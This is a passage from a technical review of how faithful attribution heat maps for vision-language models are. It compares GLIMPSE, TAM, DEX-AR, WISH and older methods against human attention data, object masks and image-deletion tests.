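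The correction could also be applied to image patches. Without it, any comparison of soft maps for VLMs has the same weakness. The correction does not solve the baseline problem, because the test still replaces the removed words with zeros, an input the model never receives from ordinary text.

### Regions that count against the answer

A map can also identify an influential region but get the direction of its influence wrong. For example, a banner in the tennis photograph might advertise a grass-court tournament and make the model less sure of the answer "clay". If the map marks the banner in red, readers will think it supports that answer.

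The area under a deletion curve can hide this error. If removing the top-ranked quarter raises support and removing the next quarter destroys it, the scores might be 1, 1.1, 0.2, 0 and 0, for an area of 0.45. A map whose first region does support the answer might give 1, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0, for an area of 0.5. Because a lower area is better, the map with the wrong first region gets the better score.

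The faithfulness violation test of Liu and colleagues checks the direction separately. For each input, they take the feature $x^*$ with the largest score $w(x^*)$, ignoring its sign. They remove it and record the change in the model's confidence in its original answer $\hat y$:

$$\Delta C = f(x)_{\hat y} - f(x\setminus x^*)_{\hat y}$$

A case counts as a violation if $w(x^*)$ and $\Delta C$ have opposite signs, which means the map marks a suppressing feature as supportive, or the reverse. The results are averaged over three ways of removing a feature: cutting it out of the sequence, blocking attention to it, and replacing it with a neutral mask (a vector of zeros for an image region).

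On VQA 2.0, raw attention produced violations in 40% of cases, and attention multiplied by its gradient in 6%. To find out why, Liu and colleagues multiplied attention separately by the sign of the gradient and by its size. The violation rates were 27% and 25%, so both parts are needed. The sign shows the direction of a feature's influence, and the size helps to pick a feature with strong influence.

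For the two transformer models that answered visual questions, random scores, used as a control, produced violations in 46.8% of cases on average. Raw attention (45.4%) and rollout (43.4%) were hardly any better, while relevancy propagation produced 21.2%. Using gradients did not by itself lower the rate, since the input multiplied by its gradient reached 50.1%. Ryu and Wallraven later used this method for their maps of traffic videos. Their VLMs were newer and much larger, so the figure may not apply to them, but it is a reason to check.

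Two common faithfulness scores did not reveal this problem. On two of the visual question answering models, raw attention had about 40% violations but still scored as well as or better than attention multiplied by its gradient. Liu and colleagues explain that these scores are computed by removing many features at once, so a mistake about the top feature doesn't show in the total.

The violation test examines only one feature per input and counts a tiny change in confidence the same as a large one, so features with almost no effect will produce violations about half the time. Like every test of this kind, it also depends on how one removes the feature. It is especially useful for maps with negative scores. *Tracing the Evidence* ranks regions by the size of their scores regardless of sign, so if a map correctly marks the banner as strong evidence against "clay", the deletion test would remove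 the banner early. Support for "clay" would then rise and the deletion score would get worse, even though the map was right.

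## Two opposite findings on the same human data

Xing et al. and Shen both compared VLM heat maps with VQA-HAT, a set of human attention maps that workers made by sharpening parts of blurred photographs. Xing et al. found a rank correlation of about −0.20 and concluded that VLMs can focus on very different regions from people. Shen found a correlation of about +0.25 and argued that the earlier result came from the attribution method rather than from the VLMs themselves.

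### The two measurements

Xing and colleagues used their adapted version of iGOS++, which searches for the map that scores best on the deletion and insertion tests. They think a model's attention does not have to agree with people's, so they did not expect a match. Shen used GLIMPSE, which combines attention weights with gradients.

| Study | Model | Method | Rank correlation | Overlap (IoU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
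| Xing and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5 | Adapted iGOS++ | −0.201 ± 0.003 | 0.010 |
| Xing and colleagues | LLaVA-OneVision | Adapted iGOS++ | −0.195 ± 0.004 | 0.012 |
| Shen | Qwen2.5-VL-32B | GLIMPSE | 0.248 ± 0.008 | 0.28 |

These figures come from the July 2025 version of GLIMPSE, which tested only one model. In a revised abstract, Shen reports comparing GLIMPSE with six other methods on eight models and two benchmarks. GLIMPSE had the strongest overall faithfulness and the closest agreement with VQA-HAT.

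The two studies tested no models in common, so part of the gap may reflect a real difference between models. The models' vision encoders may matter more than their size. In other tests, Xing and colleagues found that the vision architecture had a significant effect on where the models focused (p = 0.0008), while the size of the language model did not (p = 0.121).

The questions differ too. Shen kept only open-ended questions for which at least three workers had made a map, and averaged those maps. Averaging removes some of each worker's quirks, which raises the score of any map that agrees with people at all. If a model's map correlates at $r$ with single human maps, and those maps correlate at $\rho$ with one another, its correlation with an average of $k$ of them is roughly

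$$r_k = r\,\sqrt{\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}}$$

Maps from different people in VQA-HAT correlate at 0.623, so averaging three of them multiplies the score by about 1.16. A score of 0.248 against averaged maps therefore corresponds to about 0.21 against single ones. Averaging has only a small effect on the score and cannot turn a negative correlation into a positive one.

Xing and colleagues do not say which questions they used. If the ± values are standard errors and scores varied from question to question by about the same amount in both studies, they used four to seven times as many questions as Shen. The two samples then probably differ, and a different choice of questions could shift the result in either direction.

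### Can sparse maps explain the negative result?

Shen suspects that the iGOS++ search "rewards pixelated sparsity over holistic evidence", so its maps mark a few scattered pixels where people mark whole objects. This would explain the low overlap. IoU (intersection over union) is the area two maps share divided by the area they cover together. If workers sharpened 50 of an image's 196 cells and the model's map marks only two cells, both among the 50, the IoU is only 2/50, or 0.04. A useless map that marks every cell gets 50/196, or about 0.26, which is close to the 0.28 for GLIMPSE. Unless both maps cover similar areas, IoU mostly measures how much of the image a map marks.

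Sparsity does not explain the rank correlation as easily. With ties broken at random, the map with two well-placed cells would score about +0.02. Maps that only mark some cells and leave the rest tied could score −0.20 if, for example, the two maps being compared each marked about a quarter of the image and did not overlap. The iGOS++ search penalizes large marked areas, so this can hardly be the usual case.

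The negative correlation more likely comes from the ranking of the cells that the iGOS++ maps barely mark. These cells make up most of the image, and rank correlation includes them all. If the small values left over from the search tend to be lower near the middle, where people's maps concentrate, the correlation will be negative even when the hottest spot is in the right place. Another possible explanation is that the LLaVA models did rely on regions that people left blurred. To test which explanation is right, one could set all values below some threshold to zero and recompute the correlation.

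### How GLIMPSE builds a map

GLIMPSE resembles the relevancy propagation of Chefer and colleagues but adds weights at each stage. It takes one forward pass, plus one backward pass for each answer token.

For an answer token $t$, the backward pass gives the gradient of the token's logit with respect to every attention weight. As in relevancy propagation, the method multiplies each attention weight by its gradient and drops the negative products. Chefer and colleagues then average over the heads of a layer. GLIMPSE gives more weight to heads that carry more evidence. For layer $\ell$, with head weights $w_{\ell h}$ that sum to one, the combined attention is

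$$\bar A_\ell = \sum_h w_{\ell h}\,\big(\nabla A_{\ell h}\odot A_{\ell h}\big)^+$$

A temperature setting controls how strongly the weights favour the leading heads. A few heads dominate at a low temperature, and the result approaches a plain average as the temperature rises.

The layers also get weights. A layer's weight $\lambda_\ell$ depends on how much relevance it carries for the token and on a depth prior, a built-in preference for later layers. The depth prior has a temperature of its own. In simplified form, the method then updates the running table $R$ of how relevant each token is to each other token:

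$$R \leftarrow R + \lambda_\ell\,\bar A_\ell\,R$$

Each layer's update adds to the relevance already in the table. Without $\lambda_\ell$, the update is the rule of Chefer and colleagues. The entries of row $t$ that belong to visual tokens form a token-level map, $R(t,\mathcal V)$.

To get a response-level map, GLIMPSE averages the token-level maps with a weight for each token. The weight is the product of the model's confidence $p_t$, which is the probability it gave the token, and the token's relevance to the prompt $a_t$, scaled so that the weights of all tokens sum to one:

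$$\beta_t = \frac{p_t\,a_t}{\sum_k p_k\,a_k}, \qquad \tilde R_{\mathcal V} = \sum_t \beta_t\,R(t,\mathcal V)$$

Suppose an answer has three tokens: "a" with a confidence of 0.99 and a prompt relevance of 0.1, "clay" with 0.9 and 0.5, and "professional" with 0.4 and 0.2. Multiplying each token's confidence by its relevance gives 0.099, 0.45 and 0.08, so the map for "clay" makes up about 72% of the final map.

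Unlike the method of Xing and colleagues, GLIMPSE does not compare a token's probability with and without the image. It can therefore give a large weight to a token that the model could have predicted from the text, such as the later pieces of the name "Leonardo". The model's confidence in these pieces is high, and only low prompt relevance could keep their maps out of the total.

### Agreement depends on the attribution method

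Shen computed maps with several methods for the same model and questions. The older methods produce a map for each token, so Shen averaged these maps over the answer. The NSS figures are for the 5% of locations that people marked most strongly.

| Method | NSS | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Raw attention weights | 0.485 | 0.015 |
| Attention rollout | −0.082 | −0.010 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.267 | 0.020 |
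| Relevancy propagation, all layers | −0.205 | −0.153 |
| Relevancy propagation, last 12 layers | 0.591 | 0.171 |
| GLIMPSE | 1.014 | 0.248 |

With the same model and data, the rank correlations range from −0.153 to 0.248, a spread of 0.40. The gap between the two studies is 0.45, so the choice of method alone could explain most of their disagreement. This is untested, because Shen did not run iGOS++ on Qwen2.5-VL in this comparison. The figures are still a strong reason not to infer where VLMs "look" from how well a single method agrees with people.

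The two measures also give different results for raw attention. Its NSS is 0.485, so its values are somewhat higher where people marked most strongly, but its rank correlation is near zero, so their order over the rest of the image is no better than chance.

*AnswerMap* found a similar spread when it compared heat maps with the place the model pointed to when asked to locate an object, instead of with human maps. For Qwen3-VL-4B, the NSS at that place was −0.22 for attention weights from the best layer, −0.16 for rollout, 0.33 for relevancy propagation, 1.04 for occlusion and 1.36 for *AnswerMap*'s own method. That method shows the model strips of the image one at a time. The last three methods ranked in the same order when *AnswerMap* deleted the regions they marked and counted changed answers. Agreement with a reference can thus indicate which methods are more faithful if the reference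 comes from the model. But pointing is also an output, and a model may point to an object it did not use to answer another question.

Higher agreement with human attention does not by itself show that GLIMPSE explains the models better. Shen's argument assumes that the models rely on much the same regions as people, which is what the two studies disagree about. If the LLaVA models used other regions, a faithful method would have to produce heat maps with low agreement. The choice between the methods has to be based on tests that alter the image. So far, iGOS++ has led in such tests by Xing and colleagues, on measures that its search optimizes, and GLIMPSE has led in Shen's.

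Results from robot navigation models are a reason for caution about gradient-weighted attention, on which GLIMPSE is built. *Do Navigation VLA Models Ground What They Are Told?* (2026) examines models that steer a robot using camera images and written instructions. It compares the gradient-weighted attention on a landmark with the models' response to interventions on that landmark, relative to a matched control. Across 23 configurations, the rank correlations were all positive, but the median was only 0.047 and the highest was 0.182. These models produce movements instead of sentences, so the figures may not apply to answers about photographs.

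### The depth prior

Shen removed or changed one part of GLIMPSE at a time and measured agreement with the human maps again.

| Change | NSS | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.014 | 0.248 |
| Heads averaged equally | 0.990 | 0.239 |
| No layer relevance | 0.918 | 0.213 |
| Weaker depth prior (temperature 1.0 instead of 0.2) | 0.883 | 0.209 |
| No depth prior | −0.210 | −0.167 |
| Last 20 layers only | 0.984 | 0.237 |
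| No weighting by prompt relevance | 0.899 | 0.203 |
| No weighting by confidence | 0.798 | 0.185 |
| Neither token weight | 0.780 | 0.172 |

Most of the changes lower agreement a little. Without the depth prior, agreement falls below chance (−0.205) even with the other refinements in place, to about the level of relevancy propagation through all layers (−0.153). Two researchers could therefore apply GLIMPSE to the same model and questions, differ only in this setting, and report opposite findings about whether VLMs attend to the same image regions as people.

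Shen attributes the negative scores to noise from the early layers. Dropping those layers also raises the rank correlation, to 0.171 with only the last 20 layers and no depth prior. But pure noise would give scores near zero, not clearly negative ones, so the early layers seem to shift relevance away from the places that people marked. One possible cause is sink tokens, *AnswerMap*'s term for tokens that receive a lot of attention although the answer does not need them. If these tokens tend to lie in plain background, a map dominated by them will have low values where people's maps have high ones.

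The depth prior could also hide image information that the model uses. Some of the information that reaches the answer through the question's words may enter those words in early layers, and a preference for late layers would then understate its contribution. Agreement with human attention cannot show whether the prior removes noise or useful information, because removing either can make the map look more human. Comparing deletion and insertion scores with and without the prior would be more informative.

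Shen chose the settings mainly by their agreement with human attention, and the chosen settings gave the highest NSS in every comparison reported. If the same questions were used to choose the settings and to compute the final score, 0.248 is somewhat too high. The choice of temperatures could have raised it only slightly. For the head weights, temperatures of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0 gave an NSS of 1.012, 1.014 and 1.011. The decisions about which parts to include are a larger risk. Christian and colleagues avoided the problem by choosing attention heads on some images and scoring them on others, and the same could be done with VQA-HAT.

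GLIMPSE's advantage in rank correlation over the tuned older method, relevancy propagation through the last 12 layers, comes almost entirely from the token weights it uses to combine the words of an answer. Without those weights, GLIMPSE has a rank correlation of 0.172, compared with 0.171 for the older method. Shen does not report what the older method would score with the same token weights.

### A score from 2016

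The models that Das and colleagues tested on VQA-HAT in 2016 scored between 0.246 and 0.264 for agreement with human attention. GLIMPSE, applied to a model with 32 billion parameters, scored 0.248, which is within that range. A blob in the middle of the image scored 0.458, and people's attention maps scored 0.623 when compared with one another.

These numbers come from different selections of questions, and Shen compared model maps with averaged human maps, which should if anything have helped GLIMPSE. The resolution of the maps and the treatment of ties may also differ. A difference of one or two hundredths therefore doesn't show that nothing has changed since 2016. But the gap to the central blob is much larger, and none of these differences in method obviously explains it. In the revised abstract, Shen writes that VLMs agree with people substantially more than earlier methods had indicated.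 This is true of the comparison with iGOS++, but the agreement is still low.

*A Framework for Generating Artificial Datasets to Validate Absolute and Relative Position* (2025) summarizes the 2016 experiments as showing that agreement rises as models become more accurate. Qwen2.5-VL is far more accurate than the 2016 models, but its agreement score is no higher. However, the 2016 maps were attention weights that the models used directly to combine image regions, whereas GLIMPSE has to reconstruct the image's influence through dozens of layers. Models could therefore have become more like people in what they rely on without scoring higher, if the newer maps are less exact.

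The central blob is the same for every question, so it contains no information about any particular answer, and its high score does not mean that it explains answers better than GLIMPSE. To measure what GLIMPSE adds, one could remove the part that the blob predicts from both the GLIMPSE map and the human map, then correlate what remains. One could also ask two questions about the same photograph and check whether the map changes. In Christian and colleagues' experiment, the two small captioning models that agreed best with gaze barely passed this second test. Their maps for two different tasks correlated at 0.745 and 0.767, while people's maps correlated at 0.658.

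### When agreement is evidence of faithfulness

Shen accepts that agreement with people does not guarantee a faithful map, but still defends agreement as a criterion, citing work such as HINT, in which training on human attention raised accuracy. This is weak support, because Shrestha and colleagues got about the same gain by training on random regions.

A more direct check would be to put the human maps through deletion and insertion tests, as if an attribution method had produced them. The workers knew nothing about the model, so their maps cannot reflect how it works internally. Suppose hiding the regions that people sharpened weakened the model's answers faster than hiding the regions that any method marked. The model would then probably need much the same parts of the photographs as people do, and low agreement would be partly the fault of the methods, as Shen argues. If the human maps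 did badly, agreement with them would be a poor measure of faithfulness.

Such a test would need a control for the shape of the human maps, which are smooth and weighted toward the middle of the image. Both traits could raise the maps' scores regardless of what the model relied on. One could score each photograph with the human map from a different photograph, which has a similar shape but the wrong content. *AnswerMap* ran this kind of control on its own maps. When the maps came from another image, their NSS at the model's chosen point fell from 1.36 to −0.02.

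Even if the human maps are faithful on average, a map that agrees with them a little may or may not be. Suppose that the human map correlates at $a$ with what the model relied on, and a heat map correlates at $b$ with the human map. The heat map's correlation $c$ with what the model relied on can then lie anywhere in the range

$$ab - \sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)} \;\le\; c \;\le\; ab + \sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}$$

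With $a = 0.9$, which is generous, and $b = 0.25$, the range is −0.20 to 0.65, so an agreement score of 0.25 hardly limits how faithful the map can be. With $b = 0.9$, the range would be 0.62 to 1, and agreement would be strong evidence that the map is faithful.

Agreement is therefore useful evidence mainly when the model answers correctly and the photograph offers only one likely cue. If a model correctly names the colour of a fire hydrant, the answer could have come from few places other than the hydrant. A method whose maps miss the relevant object on many such questions is probably faulty. For a single question, one can check whether the human map is a fair reference by hiding the region that people marked and, separately, a random region of the same size. If only the first changes the answer, the model needed something in the region people marked, and a good map should be hot there.

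### A tennis court, a rowing boat and a restroom

Shen gives examples in which the model answered correctly but GLIMPSE's map had a negative NSS. In one, the model was asked "What type of court is this?" and said it was a clay tennis court, adding that the orange surface and visible lines are typical of clay. GLIMPSE marked the surface and the lines, while people had marked the player. In another, the model was asked whether people in a boat were going forward or backward. It answered that they appeared to be rowing backward, citing the oars and the splash. GLIMPSE marked both, while people had marked the body of the boat.

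Shen thinks the model used different but equally good evidence in these cases. This is easy to believe for the tennis court, because the surface is better evidence of clay than the player is. But the human map may not show that people judge a court's surface by looking at the player. If the workers were given the answer "tennis", they were right to uncover the player with the racket, and the model was in effect answering a different question. If they were given "clay", they could probably see the orange ground through the blur and did not need to sharpen it.

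The heat maps are also hard to interpret because each covers the whole response, including the model's stated reasons. The words "orange surface" and "lines" have their own token-level maps, which presumably mark the surface and the lines. The response-level map could therefore show what the model was describing after it had already written "clay". A map for "clay" alone would avoid this problem, and recolouring the ground would directly test whether the answer depends on the ground's colour. The same problem applies to "oars" and "splash".

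Models can also use details that people cannot see. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave people and 20 VLMs the same 960 questions, each with two possible answers. Even when people read the question first and could look for as long as they liked, each model correctly answered between 32 and 71 questions that most people got wrong. For the eleven strongest text-generating models, 76% of these questions came from three benchmarks that supplied only 30% of the full set. Kang and colleagues suggest that people may have been unable to make out small targets in large images on a screen of fixed size. On one such question, 13 of 14 text-generating models were right, but no more than two of five people were right under any viewing condition. Gaze recorded on that question would mostly show an unsuccessful search, and a faithful map of the model should differ from it.

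When the model's answer is wrong, the less faithful map can agree better with human attention. Asked "What sex uses this restroom?", the model answered that both males and females do, since the room has urinals and sinks. The correct answer was "male". GLIMPSE marked the sinks, and Shen concludes that the model gave too little weight to the urinal. If so, a map that marked the urinal would look more sensible to people but would conceal the source of the error. However, the model's answer mentions urinals, so it had apparently recognized them and still drawn the wrong conclusion, which a map of the sinks does not explain. Hiding the sinks in the image would show whether the answer depended on them.

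Hallucinated objects raise a similar problem, since there is no correct region for a map to mark. The model listed noodles among the foods in a photograph of several dishes, although the photograph showed none. The token-level map for "noodles" marked an area with nothing resembling noodles. The model's confidence in the word was low, so GLIMPSE gave it little weight in the response-level map. This weighting raises agreement with people, who had no reason to mark that area, but it also fades the part of the map that someone checking the answer for errors most needs to see.

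## Maps for single words and the use of object masks as a test

The attribution methods TAM, DEX-AR and WISH produce a separate map for each word of an answer or caption. Their developers test the maps partly by altering the image and partly by comparing them with object masks, which are outlines drawn by annotators. A mask shows where a horse is, but the model may have written "horse" for another reason.

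### TAM

A token's logit measures how well the final vector at the current position matches that token's weight vector. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Token Activation Map to Visually Explain Multimodal LLMs*, make the same comparison at the visual tokens. If $F_j$ is the final-layer vector of visual token $j$ and $w_t$ is the weight vector of the word $t$, the raw map is

$$A_t(j) = \big[F_j \cdot w_t\big]_+$$

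where the plus sign sets negative values to zero. A patch is hot for "fork" if its vector would give "fork" a high score.

In one photograph, the raw map for "fork" also marked a plate that the caption had already mentioned. To remove such interference, TAM subtracts a weighted average of the maps for the earlier words:

$$\bar A_t = \Big[A_t - s\sum_{k} \frac{r_k}{\sum_{k'} r_{k'}}\,A_k\Big]_+$$

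The weight $r_k$ is the score that the vector at earlier word $k$ gives to the current word, and least squares sets the scale $s$. Suppose the raw map for "fork" is 0.8 on the fork and 0.6 on the plate, and the interference map is 0.2 on the fork and 1.0 on the plate. Least squares gives $s \approx 0.73$, which leaves about 0.65 on the fork and nothing on the plate. A filter then removes isolated hot cells by replacing each cell with a weighted average of its 3 × 3 neighbourhood that gives the most weight to values near the median.

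The maps differ from word to word. When Li and colleagues replaced a word's map with that of a random earlier word, overlap with the object fell from 27.4% to 6.2%.

However, the model does not use the vectors that TAM reads. In each layer, the answer position uses the visual tokens' vectors from before that layer, so changing their final vectors would not change the answer. The image also usually comes before the question, so the raw map for "clay" is the same for every question about the photograph. TAM's maps show what the model has encoded at each patch, but they can't by themselves show whether the answer depended on it.

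### DEX-AR

*DEX-AR* (Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues, 2026) computes gradients with respect to the attention weights, separately in each layer. It multiplies the answer position's vector after layer $\ell$ by the vocabulary weights, as if that layer were the last, to get the chosen word's layer logit $o^\ell$. The gradient $G^{\ell,h}_j$ is how fast this logit would rise if head $h$ attended more to token $j$.

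Many heads deal mainly with text. DEX-AR therefore gives each head a weight that compares its largest gradient for any visual token with its largest gradient for any text token:

$$w^{\ell,h} = \Big(\max_{j\in\text{image}} G^{\ell,h}_j - \max_{k\in\text{text}} G^{\ell,h}_k\Big)^+, \qquad E(j)=\sum_{\ell,h} w^{\ell,h}\,\big(G^{\ell,h}_j\big)^+$$

A head with a maximum of 0.5 for the image and 0.2 for the text gets a weight of 0.3. If the numbers are reversed, its weight is zero. Bousselham and colleagues use the maximum so that a tennis ball can count as much as a large area of sky. DEX-AR uses a similar comparison to weight each word when it combines the word maps into one map for the whole answer.

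Unlike relevancy propagation, DEX-AR doesn't multiply each gradient by the attention weight, which keeps sink tokens from dominating the map. But it also means a patch can be highlighted because attending to it would help the prediction, even if the model hardly attended to it.

### Attention knockout and WISH

Attention knockout stops chosen positions from attending to chosen tokens and measures how the output changes. It sets the blocked attention weights to zero and scales up the rest so that they sum to one. *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (2026) uses this method to define a model's dependence on an image as the change in accuracy when attention to the image is blocked.

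Wahba, Iyengar and colleagues (2026), in *WISH*, apply the idea to single heads. For a set $R$ of visual tokens, the knockout score of a head is the drop in the word's layer logit when that head can no longer attend to $R$. Running a knockout for each of the 1,000 or more heads and every word is slow, so they estimate the drop from gradients:

$$\Delta^{\ell,h}(R) \approx \frac{\sum_{j\in R} A_j\,(G_j-\bar G)}{1-\sum_{j\in R}A_j}$$

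$A_j$ is the head's attention to token $j$, and $\bar G$ is the average of its gradients over all tokens, weighted by attention. If a head gives 0.3 of its attention to the ground, 0.1 to the player and 0.6 to the text, with gradients of 2, −1 and 0.5 for the word "clay", then $\bar G$ is 0.8. The estimated drop from blocking the ground is 0.3 × (2 − 0.8) / 0.7, or about 0.51, where 0.7 is the attention left on the other tokens.

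WISH computes this for the visual tokens with positive terms in the numerator, ranks all heads by the result, and keeps those before the point where the sorted scores flatten. It kept 71 of 1,024 heads for the word "sheep" in one LLaVA-1.5 caption. WISH smooths each head's map of positive gradients with a 3 × 3 median filter, then combines the maps with a weighted median that favours the highest-ranked heads.

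The estimate is accurate. Its rank correlation with exact knockouts was above 0.999 for the typical word in all six models tested. Wahba and colleagues also blocked all the selected heads from the whole image at once and measured the word's probability in the model's final output. For words naming objects in PASCAL VOC, a collection of photographs with masks for 20 kinds of object, the log-probability fell by 0.21 to 0.88 on average. A fall of 0.88 leaves the probability at about 41% of its original value. Blocking the same number of random heads changed the log-probability by at most 0.04, and blocking heads chosen by DEX-AR's weights had 69% of the effect of blocking those chosen by WISH.

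WISH has an advantage in this test because it selects heads by their estimated knockout effect. But the test measures the final output rather than the layer logit, so the result was not guaranteed.

The evidence supports WISH's choice of heads better than it supports the map. WISH uses attention weights to choose heads, but the map consists only of their gradients, so it too can mark patches that the model hardly attended to. The knockout blocks only the direct path from the image to the position that produces the word. In *What's in the Image?* (2024), a model whose generated words could not attend to the image still described it with an F1 score of 0.4, using information that the words of the prompt had taken in. When only the prompt was cut off from the image, the descriptions failed completely.

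### Scoring a map against a mask

Obj-IoU, which Li and colleagues introduced, turns the map into a yes-or-no region with an automatic threshold and computes its intersection over union (IoU) with the mask. Soft-IoU, from Bousselham and colleagues, needs no threshold. With map values $A_i$ between 0 and 1, and $M_i$ equal to 1 inside the mask and 0 outside,

$$\text{Soft-IoU}=\frac{\sum_i A_iM_i}{\sum_i A_i+\sum_i M_i-\sum_i A_iM_i}, \qquad \text{EPG}=\frac{\sum_i A_iM_i}{\sum_i A_i}$$

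The energy pointing game (EPG) measures the share of a heat map's total value that falls inside the object mask. Gong and colleagues used the same fraction as a training reward, but with a box instead of a mask.

These measures rank maps differently. Suppose a horse covers 20 of 100 cells. A map with a single hot cell on the horse gets an EPG of 100% and a Soft-IoU of 5%. A map that marks the whole horse and 20 cells of background gets 50% on both.

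This helps to explain WISH's results on PASCAL VOC and COCO. WISH had the highest Obj-IoU for all six models on PASCAL VOC and for five of them on COCO. It had the highest Soft-IoU in 9 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, but never the highest EPG. With LLaVA-1.5 on PASCAL VOC, for example, 51.0% of its maps' value lay on the object, compared with 57.2% for TAM. Wahba and colleagues suggest that WISH covers more of the object but also marks some background. The hottest point can also miss the object. In a smaller test with about 100 words per model, the hottest point was inside the mask for 82.7% of the words with BakLLaVA but only 21.6% with GLM-4.6V.

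Smoothing accounts for part of WISH's lead. Without the median filter, its average Obj-IoU on PASCAL VOC falls from 36.6% to 28.7%, slightly below TAM's 29.1%. Its deletion score also falls but remains better than TAM's and DEX-AR's.

### When the object is not the evidence

All of these scores assume that a faithful map of "horse" covers the horse. This assumption fails when the model relies on the surroundings, as with Petsiuk and colleagues' car on a road. The model may write "racket" for a few blurred pixels because it recognizes a tennis court and a player in mid-swing. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) found some evidence that surroundings matter in LLaVA-1.5. Blocking attention from the final position to the visual tokens *outside* the object in early layers lowered performance somewhat, though some of that effect may come from information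 about the object that the encoder had spread to other tokens.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that their mask measures assess plausibility, not faithfulness. They rejected tests that alter the image because a VLM may then write a different text, which leaves no fixed answer to compare. Keeping the original text fixed avoids this problem, and Gong and colleagues tested TAM this way on COCO photographs with a newer model from the same family. The table shows their results beside the mask scores. Support again runs from 0 (blank image) to 100 (intact image). AttnLRP is another method that propagates relevance back through the layers.

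| Method | Obj-IoU in Li and colleagues (%) | Support after removing the top 30% (lower is better) | Support after restoring the top 30% (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 8.2 | 73.5 | 16.0 |
| Attention rollout | 5.7 | 58.5 | 38.4 |
| AttnLRP | 9.9 | 52.9 | 45.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 21.2 | 78.3 | 28.0 |
| TAM | 27.4 | 73.3 | 45.2 |

TAM has by far the best mask score, but removing its top regions hurts the answer no more than removing those of raw attention. Rollout, with the worst mask score, does much better on removal. TAM does well when regions are restored, so its maps do carry information about the model. But the mask scores don't predict which method will do best when the image changes. The difference between the two models could explain some of this, but probably not such a large reversal.

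Wahba and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison because they change only the choice of heads and keep the model, images and map construction the same. When they used the masks to pick the 64 heads whose gradients best fitted the object, EPG rose from 38.4% to 75.6% and Obj-IoU from 36.7% to 41.3%. The deletion score, where higher is better, fell slightly from 2.19 to 2.07. The maps therefore fitted the objects much more closely but did not improve at identifying what the model relied on.

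Wahba and colleagues also ranked heads by the effect of an exact knockout on the model's final output instead of its effect on the layer logit. Obj-IoU then fell by 7.8 to 16.1 points, depending on which region they blocked. They comment that the final output may not show where a head gets its evidence. Later layers may compensate for a blocked head, for example. But someone who wants to know what the answer depended on may care more about the final output than about overlap with a mask.

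Another weakness is that Wahba and colleagues score a word against a mask only if it names an annotated object in the picture. LLaVA-1.5 described "a pie tin with a knife in it" when the picture showed scissors and no knife. WISH's map for "knife" lay on the scissors, which is a useful clue to the mistake, but the word has no mask and so isn't scored. A high average is therefore little evidence of how the maps behave when the model names something that isn't there.

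### Altering the image for six models

For tests that alter the image, both Bousselham and colleagues and Wahba and colleagues measure the model's uncertainty about a fixed text, so the direction of the scores is the reverse of the usual one. At each step, Wahba and colleagues compute the average drop in log-probability over the $T$ tokens of the target text:

$$\delta(I_b)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\log\frac{p(y_i\mid I,\,y_{<i})}{p(y_i\mid I_b,\,y_{<i})}$$

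$I$ is the intact image and $I_b$ is the altered one. If the probability of "clay" falls from 0.8 to 0.1, $\delta$ is log 8, or about 2.1. With a good map, $\delta$ rises quickly in a deletion test, so a higher area under the curve is better. In an insertion test, restoring the right regions lowers $\delta$ quickly, so a lower area is better.

The six models were Qwen3-VL-8B, LLaVA-1.5-7B, BakLLaVA, GLM-4.6V-Flash and two versions of LLaVA-OneVision. With four datasets and two tests, there were 48 comparisons, and WISH beat both TAM and DEX-AR in 40 of them. It also did better than the four older methods in most cases. But three of the 24 model-dataset pairs show how much the ranking of the methods can change.

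| Method | Qwen3-VL, PASCAL VOC: deletion ↑ | Insertion ↓ | BakLLaVA, ImageNet: deletion ↑ | Insertion ↓ | GLM-4.6V, VQA 2.0: deletion ↑ | Insertion ↓ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 1.19 | 1.05 | 2.12 | 1.50 | 1.09 | 0.74 |
| Attention × gradient | 1.29 | 0.98 | 2.22 | 1.43 | 1.14 | 0.70 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.24 | 0.94 | 2.25 | 1.43 | 1.32 | 0.67 |
| Relevancy propagation | 1.11 | 1.08 | 2.24 | 1.39 | 1.26 | 0.62 |
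| DEX-AR | 1.54 | 0.95 | 2.23 | 1.28 | 1.24 | 0.65 |
| TAM | 1.67 | 0.64 | 1.87 | 1.16 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| WISH | 1.99 | 0.59 | 2.14 | 1.06 | 1.11 | 0.72 |

On Qwen3-VL and PASCAL VOC, WISH is clearly the best method, and TAM is second for deletion. On BakLLaVA and ImageNet, TAM is last for deletion but second for insertion. On GLM-4.6V and VQA 2.0, WISH is fifth on both tests, behind methods from 2016 and 2021. WISH's advantage is largest for words in captions that the models wrote and smallest for ImageNet, where the researchers supplied a class name as the target.

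The way scores are averaged may also matter. Bousselham and colleagues reported a deletion score of 18.10 for DEX-AR and 7.49 for Grad-CAM in their own tests with BakLLaVA on ImageNet, but the two methods score nearly the same in the table above. Bousselham and colleagues average ratios of uncertainty, while Wahba and colleagues average the logarithms of such ratios. A few images on which the model fails completely can dominate an average of ratios, which may explain much of the difference between the two sets of results.

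### Maps for "a" and "the"

Li and colleagues assume that function words such as "a", "the" and "and" have no visual evidence, so their maps should be blank. Their measure, Func-IoU, averages the thresholds that separate hot from cold cells in the maps of an image's nouns, then scores a function word by the share of its map below that average. A blank map scores 100%, and a map for "a" that marks a horse in the image scores lower.

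Since a method could get a perfect Func-IoU by marking nothing, Li and colleagues combine it with Obj-IoU:

$$\text{F1-IoU}=\frac{2\cdot\text{Obj-IoU}\cdot\text{Func-IoU}}{\text{Obj-IoU}+\text{Func-IoU}}$$

On COCO, attention rollout had a Func-IoU of 96.5% and an Obj-IoU of 5.7%, for a combined score of 10.8%. The combined score was 39.1% for TAM and 30.1% for the raw maps. Subtracting the maps of earlier words, without the filter, raised Func-IoU from 51.9% to 69.0% but Obj-IoU only from 21.2% to 22.4%. The subtraction therefore mainly improved Func-IoU, which assumes that function words should have blank maps.

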